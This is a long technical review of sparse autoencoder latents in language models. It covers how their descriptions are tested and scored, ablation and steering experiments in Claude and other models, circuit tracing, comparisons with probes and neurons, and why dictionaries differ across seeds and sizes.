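Templeton and colleagues wanted to test latents in Claude 3 Sonnet for concepts that no list of characters could define. So they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, compare each latent's description with about 1,000 pieces of text on which the latent was active. Opus scored each piece 3 if the description cleanly matched the text that activated the latent, 2 or 1 if the connection was looser, and 0 if the description was irrelevant.

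The Golden Gate Bridge latent consistently scored high where it fired strongly, and essentially all of its strongest activations were on references to the bridge. Its weaker activations included other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. A latent that responds to transport infrastructure, such as trains, ferries and tunnels, showed a similar pattern. Its weak activations included mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use.

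A latent that fires on the words "Golden Gate Bridge" might be detecting only those words. To check, the researchers gave the model the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, after removing any English in parentheses. In every example they show, the Golden Gate latent had the highest average activation of any latent. It also fired on pictures of the bridge, even though they had trained the dictionary only on text. The English words can't explain these results, because neither the foreign sentences nor the pictures contain them. But the check is small and uses text mainly about the bridge, so it doesn't show how often the latent misses a passing mention.

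Some latents also respond both to instances of a concept and to discussion of it. One fires on code with security vulnerabilities and on abstract discussion of such vulnerabilities. This is good evidence that the latent represents something more general than a pattern in code, but it makes the latent harder to use for detecting unsafe code, because it may fire when the text only discusses vulnerabilities. Templeton and colleagues give a similar warning about latents related to deception, since a model can represent lying without lying.

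The code-error latent is the best example of how to test a description by trying to break it. It first caught their attention by firing on a Python function in which someone had misspelled the variable "right" as "rihgt". Each guess about what it detected suggested a case that could prove the guess wrong:

| Possible description | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in Python | The same misspelling in C and Scheme | It fires, so the description is too narrow |
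| Spelling mistakes | "Turn rihgt" in English directions | It doesn't fire, so the description is wrong |
| Spelling mistakes in code | Division by zero and invalid inputs to a function | It fires, so the description is too narrow |

The researchers then looked through more of the feature's activations and found text strings added to numbers, overflowing arrays and false assertions such as 1 == 2. They settled on the description "a broad variety of errors in code". They hadn't shown that the feature covers every kind of error, and they suspected that many other latents also represent errors.

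The tests ruled out "errors in Python" as a description of the feature because the researchers chose inputs for which two descriptions implied different activations. Reading more of the strongest examples might never have ruled it out.

### The same word in different contexts

If latents only recorded which token was present, we would learn little from them beyond the text itself. One way to rule this out is to keep a word the same and change the text around it.

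In Bricken and colleagues' dictionary of 16,384 latents, the word "the" activates one latent in text about machine learning and another in text about abstract algebra and topology. The first is associated with next words such as "dataset" and "classifier", and the second with "quotient" and "subgroup". One of their larger dictionaries has more than a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts.

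The model could have one feature for "the" and another for each subject, rather than a hundred features for "the". The SAE could then merge them, since the L1 penalty favours one active latent over two. Bricken and colleagues think the merged latents partly reflect the model itself. Separate features would raise the probability of words that follow "the" and of words that occur in physics, but a combined feature can predict more sharply what follows "the" in physics. They offer this as a reason to expect combined features, not as proof that the model has them.

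A cleaner case comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, where one latent fires on the function name "bar" when the code has defined that function to add two numbers, but not when the function multiplies them. If "bar" only calls another function, the latent fires when that other function adds and stays inactive when it multiplies. The name is the same every time, so the latent must depend on information from elsewhere in the code. These results also make it unlikely that the latent just detects a nearby plus sign, although a handful of short programs can't exclude every shortcut.

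### Automated interpretation

Running such tests by hand on millions of latents is impractical, so automated interpretation uses language models. One model, the explainer, describes a latent, and another, the scorer, uses the description to predict where the latent fires in text it hasn't seen. If the predictions are accurate, the description has captured something about the latent.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source version of this process. They ran the model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of web text and recorded the activations. For each latent, they then gave Llama 3.1 70B, the explainer, 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed. With passages this short, a million descriptions would cost about $200, but latents that depend on longer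 contexts may get bad descriptions.

One of their latents fires in phrases such as "will return to", "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back". The explainer described it as firing on prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often indicating a return or reversal. The scorer can test this in three main ways:

- In simulation, it predicts how strongly the latent fires on each token of a passage, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. This is the oldest of the three and the most expensive.
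- In detection, it reads whole passages and decides which ones activate the latent. It should accept "were forced to retreat" and reject a passage about frozen pizzas, but it doesn't have to say which word is responsible.
- In fuzzing, it sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks are in the right places. Marking "retreat" would be right and marking "forced" would probably be wrong.

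Comparing detection and fuzzing scores can be useful because a description that names the right word but not the right context, such as "the word 'the'" for the machine-learning latent, can score well on fuzzing and badly on detection.

The choice of examples affects the description as well as the score. Paulo and colleagues found that an explainer that saw only the examples that activated a latent most strongly often wrote concise, specific descriptions that failed to cover the latent's other activations. Taking examples evenly from every level of activation strength made some descriptions too broad to mean much. The source of the text also affects how many latents can be described. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, about 15% never fired in the 10 million tokens, compared with only 1% when the text was closer to what the SAE had been trained on.

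Some latents are hard to describe by the inputs that activate them. One makes the model produce words related to reputation, but the many contexts where it fires have little in common except that such a word might come next. Its detection score was only 0.6. A low score can therefore mean that the latent is meaningless, that the explainer described it poorly, or that the explainer looked at the latent's inputs instead of its effect on the model's output.

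All of these methods produce a description once and grade it. Other researchers have had models invent new inputs to test a description, as Templeton and colleagues did by hand with the code-error latent. Paulo and colleagues cite agents that run repeated experiments to find the best interpretation of a neuron in a vision model. Testing descriptions this way seems better at exposing wrong ones than grading them on ordinary text, though it takes many more steps for each latent.

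### Can the scores be trusted?

A score is useful for choosing a latent only if the latent would get about the same score again. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested this on about 250 latents from each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They changed one part of the process at a time and calculated the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between latents. A value of 1 means every latent keeps its score, and a value near 0 means the scores carry almost no lasting information about which latents are better. They consider values below 0.5 poor.

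| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The collection of text | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| The random draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| The explainer model | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| The wording of the description | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

(The first number in each pair is for Pythia and the second is for Apertus.)

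Rewording a description made little difference to simulation and detection scores, but drawing different examples from the same text had a large effect. For both scores, the ten best latents on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as chance would predict, or less. Changes in the rankings between datasets are harder to interpret, because a latent for computer code should score differently on Wikipedia. But the rankings also changed between The Pile and C4, both of which van der Ben and colleagues regard as general web text.

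Averages hid most of the changes in individual latents' scores. The mean detection score for Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. The scores may therefore still support broad claims where the gap is large, such as that latents are easier to interpret than neurons. They are much weaker evidence about a particular latent or about two similar SAE designs. SAE design accounted for at most 11% of the variation in any score, less than scoring choices did.

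Each collection had only 320,000 tokens, about a thirtieth of what Paulo and colleagues used, so many latents probably had few examples. Larger samples might give steadier scores. The study also measured only whether the scores were consistent, and consistent scores can still be wrong.

### Measuring what a latent misses

Even a reliable detection score would reveal little about recall. Suppose the latent with 95% precision and 19% recall has 5,000 relevant tokens, scattered through a sample of 10 million. If the scorer gets 32-token passages, at most about 1.3% of them contain a token that the latent missed. On average, 100 random passages on which the latent is inactive would therefore include about one of its misses, which would hardly change the score.

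One remedy is to find or write text that matches the latent's description and check whether the latent fires. If it doesn't, the description may be wrong. Suppose the latent with 19% recall detects its concept only in legal documents, where the concept occurs on 1,000 tokens, and fires on 950 of them. The description was then too broad, and the latent's recall under a corrected description is 95%.

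Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured a latent's sensitivity without using a description of the latent. They collected 15 passages that activate the latent, including the ten in the sample that activate it most strongly, and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten similar texts. The latent's sensitivity is the fraction of the new texts that activate it. When they added an automated description to the instructions, the new texts became less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

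Tian and colleagues applied the test to a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B. Most of the latents they tested did well. But of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 fired on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 fired on no more than a fifth. They conclude that many interpretable latents have poor sensitivity, though 82 is only about 6% of the group. Sensitivity correlated only weakly with the interpretability score (0.24), so one is a poor substitute for the other.

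To test whether the new texts were simply bad imitations, the researchers had people compare texts with a latent's real examples without knowing where each text came from. People rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the latent as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of the real passages that did activate it. This is fairly convincing evidence that bad imitation doesn't explain the failures, although the test involved only 62 of the failed texts and 24 of the real passages. It also can't rule out that a latent tracks some distinction that people don't notice.

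The bigger limitation is that they tested only 2,061 of the 10,000 latents they sampled. They left out any that fired too rarely to provide 15 examples in 2 million tokens, and any that often stopped firing when they shortened the passages. The 6% therefore applies to fairly common latents that need little context, and the rest could be better or worse.

Latents in larger dictionaries were less sensitive on average. Sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for dictionaries of about 65,000 latents and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those of about a million. The decline remained after the researchers controlled for how often the latents fired. One known cause of missed cases is absorption, in which a specific latent fires in place of a general one. Matryoshka SAEs, which are meant to reduce absorption, also became less sensitive as their dictionaries grew.

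## Does changing a feature change behaviour, and do simpler methods do as well?

A latent can track a concept perfectly without the model using it. For example, a latent might fire on all French text and nothing else, while the later layers detect French from a different direction that is also active on all French text. The latent would have perfect precision and recall, but removing it would not change the model's output. Researchers therefore test whether the model uses a latent by changing the latent's activation while the model runs.

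Let x be the activation vector at some token, d the latent's decoder direction and f its activation there. Setting the activation to a new value c changes the vector to

new x = x + (c − f)d.

The rest of the vector stays the same, including whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct. Ablation sets c to zero, while steering usually sets it far above the latent's normal range or below zero. An SAE latent's activation is never negative in ordinary use, so a negative c does more than switch the latent off.

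Ablation can miss latents that the model uses. Suppose a model answers a question correctly as long as at least one of two latents is active. Ablating either one alone changes nothing, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that the model uses neither, even though ablating both would make the answer wrong. A steering effect shows that a latent can change the output, but not necessarily that it does so on ordinary text, because a large enough push may work by a route that the model never normally takes.

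### Removing latents

A latent's encoder determines which texts activate it, but its effect depends on the decoder direction it adds to the residual stream. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, predicted this effect from the weights alone. They multiplied each decoder direction by the matrix that converts the model's final vector into a score, or logit, for every token. The result shows which tokens the latent should promote if its output reaches the end of the model unaltered. One latent in Gemma 2 9B, for example, promotes "trusted", "distrust" and "mistrust".

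About a quarter of the latents in two Gemma 2 models promoted a coherent group of tokens, based on thresholds chosen partly by inspection. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from almost none in the early layers to more than half in the last. Many of the latents in its early layers instead matched particular input tokens.

They then ablated 100 of the coherent latents per layer in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, each on the text that activated it most strongly, and measured the change in the logit of the token it should promote most. For comparison, they ablated a latent of matched size that was active at the same position but promoted no coherent group. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for the coherent latents, depending on the model and layer, and between 0.02 and 0.13 for the comparison latents. If all other logits stay the same, a change of 0.8 alters the odds of a token by a factor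 of 2.2, and a change of 0.13 by a factor of 1.14.

This is good evidence that the coherent latents affect predictions, though the test favours them. Liu and Deng selected them because they point towards particular tokens, and tested them where they were most active. The results are much less informative about the other latents, some of which may matter in ways that no list of tokens would show. For example, a latent can change how strongly later positions attend to the token on which it fires.

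Testing latents one at a time would be enough if their effects added up. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) tested this in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*. They took the 16 most active latents at one token, removed many subsets of them, and measured the effect on behaviours such as copying a word or making a verb agree with its subject. They then predicted the result for new subsets by adding up individual effects, and calculated how much of the variation the sum failed to explain. In the example of the two interchangeable latents, even the best possible sum would leave a third of the variation unexplained.

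Real latents did much better than that in the easier cases. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral 7B, the median unexplained share was 2.2%, compared with 12.0% when the researchers divided the same total contribution among randomly rotated directions. The SAE's own directions beat the rotated ones in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour, which suggests that the dictionary splits activations in a way that suits the model's later computation. But random rotations are a weak baseline, and some other set of directions might do better than the SAE's.

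Interactions between latents mattered more when the researchers combined steering directions. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, ranking combinations by the sum of their individual effects gave a correlation of 0.59 with their true order. Including interactions between pairs raised the correlation to 0.78. The effects of steering latents individually therefore only moderately predict the effect of steering them together.

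### Steering Claude 3 Sonnet

In the best-known steering experiments, from 2024, Templeton and colleagues produced the Golden Gate result mentioned earlier by holding the bridge latent at ten times its highest recorded activation. Holding the latent for transport infrastructure at five times its maximum made the model mention a bridge where it otherwise would not have. In both cases the latent was inactive on the original prompt, and the researchers had based their descriptions only on texts where it was active. The experiments were therefore a real test of the descriptions, but a fairly easy one, because a latent that only made words about bridges more likely could have passed it.

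The code-error latent from the previous section gives stronger evidence. The researchers gave the model a correct Python function that adds two numbers, followed by a call to add 1 and 2. When they set the latent to three times its maximum, the model predicted an error message saying that Python can't add two integers. They then used the function in which "right" was misspelled as "rihgt" and set the latent to minus five times its maximum. The model predicted the answer 3 despite the misspelling. When they added a prompt for another line of code, the model rewrote the function with the spelling corrected, although this result depended on the exact wording of the prompt. The latent therefore responds to code that will fail and also influences whether the model predicts an error.

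They also steered the latent that fires on functions that add. The prompt contained a function that multiplies its two inputs and asked for its output on 1 and 2. The model normally answers 2. With the addition latent set to five times its maximum, it answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum. Since the answer came before the explanation, the model may partly have been justifying what it had already written. But an unsteered run also gave evidence that the latent affects the answer. When the model worked out the result of code that did involve addition, the latent was among the ten with the largest estimated effect.

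These are all single examples that the researchers chose to show. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) followed up with standard tests on 29 latents related to social bias and political views, again in Claude 3 Sonnet. The company varied the strength of steering from −20 to 20. Between −5 and 5, general knowledge suffered relatively little, and beyond that range it fell sharply for all 29 latents. Even within the safe range, the effects only partly matched the descriptions:

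| Latent | What Anthropic measured | Reported change as steering increased |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-abortion stance | Anti-abortion answers | +50% |
| Left-wing ideologies | Anti-abortion answers | −47% |
| Awareness of gender bias | Gender bias | +10% |
| Awareness of gender bias | Age bias | +13% |
| Anti-abortion stance | Anti-immigration answers | +21.6% |
| Immigration | Anti-immigration answers | +3.9% |

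The top two rows show the expected effects. But turning up a latent for awareness of gender bias increased gender bias, and it increased age bias even more. The anti-abortion latent also moved answers about immigration much further than the immigration latent did. We can't tell which way a latent will push the model just from a description of when it fires, and Anthropic concluded that there is no inherent reason for when a latent fires to correspond to its effect on the model.

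Two latents, one for neutrality and one for considering multiple perspectives, reduced bias in all nine categories of the main bias test. Turning up the multiple-perspectives latent cut the age-bias score by 17% and the disability-bias score by 7%, without lowering accuracy on that test.

The experiment covered only 29 latents out of millions, and its results were noisy because it estimated each answer's probability from only ten samples. Anthropic steered the model while it processed the question as well as while it answered, so some of the unexpected effects could come from a change in how the model interpreted the question.

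### From single latents to circuits

A latent that affects the output receives information from other parts of the model and passes it on. A circuit is a set of connected units that accounts for a particular behaviour. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built circuits from SAE latents in Pythia-70M and tested them on subject–verb agreement.

Their method compares two texts that differ only in the number of the subject, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". Define the model's preference for the plural verb as

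m = log P(are) − log P(is).

The effect of a latent is the change in m on "The teacher" when the latent's activation is replaced by its value on "The teachers". Running the model again for every latent would take far too long, so the researchers estimated the effects from gradients:

estimated effect = (activation on the other text − activation on this text) × slope of m.

For example, suppose a latent has an activation of 2 on "The teacher" and 0 on "The teachers", and each extra unit of activation lowers m by 0.4. The estimated effect of changing the activation from 2 to 0 is (0 − 2) × (−0.4) = 0.8, which more than doubles the probability of "are" relative to "is". This estimate assumes a constant slope between the two activations. The slope often varies in the earliest layers, so Marks and colleagues added up the slopes at ten points between the two activations.

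They kept the latents with the largest effects and checked the resulting circuit by replacing everything outside it with average activations. Its faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that survives:

faithfulness = (m with the circuit alone − m with everything averaged) / (m of the full model − m with everything averaged).

Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. The researchers point out that this comparison favours the SAEs, because some of the nodes are error terms. Each error term holds everything that an SAE failed to reconstruct at one place, so it can carry far more information than a neuron. Performance dropped severely without the error terms from the residual stream.

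One circuit, examined by hand, handles sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete", not "managers". Some latents detected the number of the main subject, others detected the relative clause and helped carry the subject's number to the end of the clause, and others promoted singular or plural verbs. This is a sensible account of how a model could solve the problem, but the circuit had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21, so most of the behaviour depended on parts of the model that the account leaves out.

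### How Claude gets from Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced circuits in a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents in place of the model's MLPs. *Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper, calls the result a replacement model. For each prompt, they added error terms to make up for the differences between the replacement and the original, and copied the attention patterns from the original. They could then calculate how much each latent contributed to later ones and draw the strongest contributions as an attribution graph. Since the attention patterns are copied, the graph can't show why the model attended to one word rather than another.

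One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. After the researchers had grouped latents with similar meanings, the graph showed the following steps:

1. Latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas.
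2. Latents for the word "capital" activate latents that make the model more likely to name a capital city.
3. The Texas latents and the capital-naming latents together activate latents that promote "Austin".

The graph also contained a shortcut that ran alongside these steps, so both explanations are partly right.

A graph of the replacement model is only a hypothesis about Claude, so the researchers tested it by intervening in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas latents, the Texas latents weakened but the capital-naming ones barely changed, and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the capital-naming latents, Claude completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

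The most convincing test used a second prompt, about the state containing Oakland, to find latents for California. When the researchers returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas latents and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". A general disturbance would be very unlikely to produce the capital of the state the researchers had inserted, though it might have caused some other wrong answer. Substituting places that aren't US states sometimes required a stronger intervention.

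Where researchers intervene can matter as much as which latent they change. In one example, Claude completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. The researchers suppressed these latents and activated one for "green" at different positions. This changed the probability of the final word only when done at the line break, which is strong evidence that Claude had planned the rhyme there. They found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the transcoder missed some of the latents.

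Lindsey and colleagues say that, in their own judgement rather than on a fixed test, their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that even these successes capture only a small part of what the model does. A graph can predict the right answer but get the intermediate steps wrong. A latent in a cross-layer transcoder can write to many later layers at once, so the transcoder may reproduce in one step what the model does in several. The way the interventions work also guarantees that some of the effects on other latents match the graph, so the researchers put most weight on changes in the model's output.

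### When labels or prompts are enough

A researcher who already knows which concept to look for can often do without a dictionary. Given some texts about the concept and some about other things, the simplest method is to average the activation vectors of each group and subtract:

direction = average over texts with the concept − average over texts without it.

The resulting direction can be used to detect the concept or steer the model, as a latent can. A probe also gives a direction, but one trained to separate the two groups as well as possible. Both methods use labels to target a chosen concept. Latents are trained without labels to help reconstruct activations, so anyone who wants one for a particular concept has to find it among thousands or millions of others.

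The available comparisons mostly favour methods trained on labelled data. Arora and colleagues cite two from 2025 in which these supervised methods often outperformed dictionaries. One is AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues for detecting concepts and steering with them, and the other is a study of probes by Kantamneni and colleagues. Google DeepMind also published negative results that year from using SAEs on practical tasks.

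Prompting is simpler still, because it only involves asking the model to behave differently. In a preliminary experiment on questions about abortion and immigration, Anthropic found that prompting changed the intended answers and disturbed others about as much as steering with latents. If the aim is only to change what a model says, steering has no clear advantage over prompting, and training a dictionary takes far more resources than writing a prompt.

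The main reply is that a dictionary needs no labels, and sometimes the right labels don't exist. Marks and colleagues constructed an extreme case. They trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses by their biographies, but all the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women. The classifier could therefore succeed by detecting gender, and nothing in the labels would reveal the mistake. The researchers found the 67 latents that mattered most to the classifier, read the texts that activated them, and ablated the 55 that seemed irrelevant to the profession. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

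| Method | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender | Accuracy on the worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Probe on chosen concepts | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| Ablating 55 neurons, chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Ablating 55 latents, chosen by reading | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retraining on the original data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
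| Training with balanced labels | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

(A classifier that ignored gender would score about 50% in the middle column.)

Ablating latents worked much better than ablating neurons, even though the researchers chose the neurons using balanced labels. They had also planned to select neurons by reading, but gave up because almost none were interpretable. As the last row shows, balanced labels would have been enough to train an equally good classifier directly, but the latents gave almost the same result without those labels.

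This is the clearest practical advantage for latents in any of these comparisons, but it comes from one small model and one pair of professions. The researchers also built the problem around gender, so they had some idea of what they might find when they read the latents. Finding and removing a bias that nobody had planted or suspected would be more impressive.

### Circuits without a dictionary

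The neurons in these comparisons may have been a poor choice. After the neurons in an MLP fire, a matrix mixes their activations and writes the result into the residual stream. Marks and colleagues used the coordinates of that mixed output as their "neurons". Arora and colleagues used the activations before the mixing, where each number belongs to one neuron. In Llama 3.1 8B, this made the circuits for subject–verb agreement about 100 times smaller. SAE circuits were still somewhat smaller, but a better way of estimating each unit's effect closed the gap. The circuit of about 200 neurons mentioned at the start of this report comes from this work. The earlier figure of 1,500 neurons is therefore weak evidence on whether circuits need a dictionary.

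Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas experiment, using neurons in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Their method selected 257 neurons, and they picked out 23 of these with especially meaningful descriptions. The 23 fell into six groups that matched the ones in Claude, including groups for Dallas, Texas and naming a capital. When they scaled each group's activations up or down, the model's top answer changed for five of the six. For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state.

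Changing the activation of just one neuron from the capital-naming group made the model answer with the state instead of its capital, such as "Texas" instead of "Austin", on most of 50 similar questions. This result is compatible with superposition, but it shows that an individual neuron can have a clear role in a particular task.

The neurons are easier to find than to understand, because a reasonably complete circuit still has too many for a person to interpret one by one. The six groups come from fewer than a tenth of the neurons the method selected. *ADAG* (2026) automates the interpretation by grouping neurons with similar causes and effects and then describing each group. Circuits made of latents have much the same problem, and Lindsey and colleagues also grouped their latents by hand.

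As with the agreement circuit, these results don't show that the neurons are monosemantic, since they may do something unrelated on text that isn't about capitals. Latents also don't simply duplicate individual neurons. For 82% of a random sample of latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found no neuron in any earlier layer whose activation had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent's.

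Whether a dictionary is worth training therefore depends on the job. For tracing how a model produces a known behaviour, neurons now look like a serious alternative, and they leave no reconstruction error. For detecting a known concept, a probe is usually the better choice if there are labels. The case for a dictionary is strongest when someone wants a unit for a specific concept but has no labels for it, or doesn't yet know which concepts to look for. Neurons also have the advantage of being part of the model, so two teams studying the same model have the same neurons, while each team that trains a dictionary gets its own latents.

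## Would a different dictionary find the same features?

Suppose a researcher wants to know which training documents produced a latent for Arabic script. It makes sense to first retrain the dictionary on the same model and check whether the latent reappears. If it doesn't, it probably came from the dictionary's training rather than the model's, so there may be no training documents to trace it to.

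### Changing only the random seed

An SAE starts training from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M, changing only the seed. Both had 32,768 latents and saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

Latents come in no particular order, so the researchers first paired them using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They measured similarity as the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. They paired the latents once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time.

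Only 42% of the latents were shared. For an SAE with 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Training seven more SAEs on Pythia gave nine dictionaries to compare, and about 35% of an average dictionary's latents still appeared in none of the others. The share of unique latents falls as dictionaries are added, but the curve fitted to it levels off above zero, which suggests that some latents would stay unique however many dictionaries one trained.

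Some unshared latents seem meaningful. Latents found in more dictionaries had higher detection scores on average, but one latent with no real counterpart responds to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description scored 0.87. A single score is weak evidence because these scores vary so much with the examples drawn, but the description is specific enough to be plausible.

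These percentages depend heavily on the settings. Overlap fell when the dictionaries had more latents or more of them active at once, and rose with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of smaller L1 dictionaries for GPT-2 had found more than 90% of latents in common.

Two dictionaries can also represent the same thing without sharing any latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites an example from Engels and colleagues, who found a cluster of GPT-2 latents whose reconstructions place the days of the week around a circle. A circle spans two dimensions, so no single direction can represent the day. Engels and colleagues argue that some features are multi-dimensional in this way.

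Suppose one dictionary covers the plane with latents at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another with latents at 60°, 180° and 300°. Each needs at least three latents because activations can't be negative. With the right activations, either set can reconstruct every point on the circle exactly, using at most two latents at a time. But each latent is at least 60° from every latent in the other set, a cosine similarity of at most 0.5, so none would count as shared.

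Paulo and Belrose mention features of this kind as a possible cause of the disagreement between seeds. Some evidence supports the general idea. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the latents that changed with the seed carried little information for reconstruction or prediction, and clustered in small subspaces that recurred across seeds. If that holds generally, it would be better to trace the subspace than any one latent in it.

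### Changing the size of the dictionary

When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same model, several narrower latents often replace a single one. This is called feature splitting. The smallest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained for Claude 3 Sonnet had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. In the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues, a latent for base64 text split into three, one each for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text.

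Splitting does little harm if the aim is to understand what a model represents, because the narrow latents are easy to recognise as related. It matters more for tracing features to training data, because the model may have learned about San Francisco's bridges and the city's tech companies from different documents. The documents that tracing identifies could therefore depend on which dictionary is used.

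Some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would produce a final list of features. Leask and colleagues call the units on such a list canonical if the list is unique and complete and each unit is atomic, meaning it can't be divided further. They tested completeness and atomicity, mainly with eight dictionaries for GPT-2 Small that ranged from 768 to 98,304 latents.

To test whether a smaller dictionary was complete, they added latents to it from a larger one, a technique they call stitching. If the reconstruction error falls, the latent adds something the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already represented the same thing and now counts it twice. Latents whose cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 were generally new. The second-smallest dictionary, with 1,536 latents, had 657 with no close match in the smallest.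 One of them responds to the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the smaller dictionary's error was 0.59 higher than at other times, while the larger dictionary's was 0.29 higher. Small dictionaries therefore leave out some features altogether, as well as merging others.

One way to test whether latents are atomic is to train a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. For a dictionary with 49,152 latents, a meta-SAE with 2,304 latents of its own (meta-latents) used about four of them to reconstruct each direction. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, space, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

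Sparsity explains why a dictionary would learn such compounds. Leask and colleagues use the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough to describe any coloured shape, with two active at a time. A dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, needs only one. Suppose that "blue" and "square" are directions of length 1 at right angles. Their sum has length √2, so:

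| Dictionary | Code for a blue square | Active latents | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours and shapes | "Blue" at 1, "square" at 1 | 2 | 2λ |
| Combinations | "Blue square" at 1.41 | 1 | 1.41λ |

Both codes reconstruct the input perfectly, so the loss favours the second, even if colour and shape are entirely separate in the model.

This is a good argument against reading each latent as a basic unit, though the experiment isn't conclusive. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the Einstein latent may contain something that the pieces leave out. The pieces also come from a sparse dictionary, so they could be compounds themselves. Leask and colleagues didn't test dictionaries as large as the ones for Claude. They recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task, and are unsure whether canonical units exist.

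### Absorption

A dictionary usually needs extra latents to represent a compound like "blue square", but it needs none when one concept always implies another. In that case, a specific latent fires in place of a general one. This is called absorption, and it is harder to notice.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this by asking Gemma 2 2B for the first letter of a word, a task that always has a clear correct answer. Each prompt began with a few examples, such as "tartan" paired with T. They also trained a probe for each letter and looked for the latent closest to each probe.

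One dictionary had a latent that fired on words starting with S. It did fairly well, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.81. But it didn't fire on "short", although a probe for words starting with S classified the word correctly. A latent for the word "short" fired instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the first latent's, but its activation was about five times as strong. It therefore added about as much of the "starts with S" direction to the residual stream as the first latent normally would.

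Ablating the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for S far more than ablating any other latent. After the researchers removed the part of the "short" latent's direction along the probe, ablating the rest had no significant effect. So the model was getting the first letter of "short" from the latent for the word.

The sparsity penalty rewards absorption for the same reason that it rewards "blue square". Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and c the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. Since the word "short" always starts with S, its activation is p + c:

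| Input | Separate latents | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Another word starting with S (p) | p at 1, penalty λ | p at 1, penalty λ |
| "Short" (p + c) | p at 1 and c at 1, penalty 2λ | One latent along p + c at 1.41, penalty 1.41λ |

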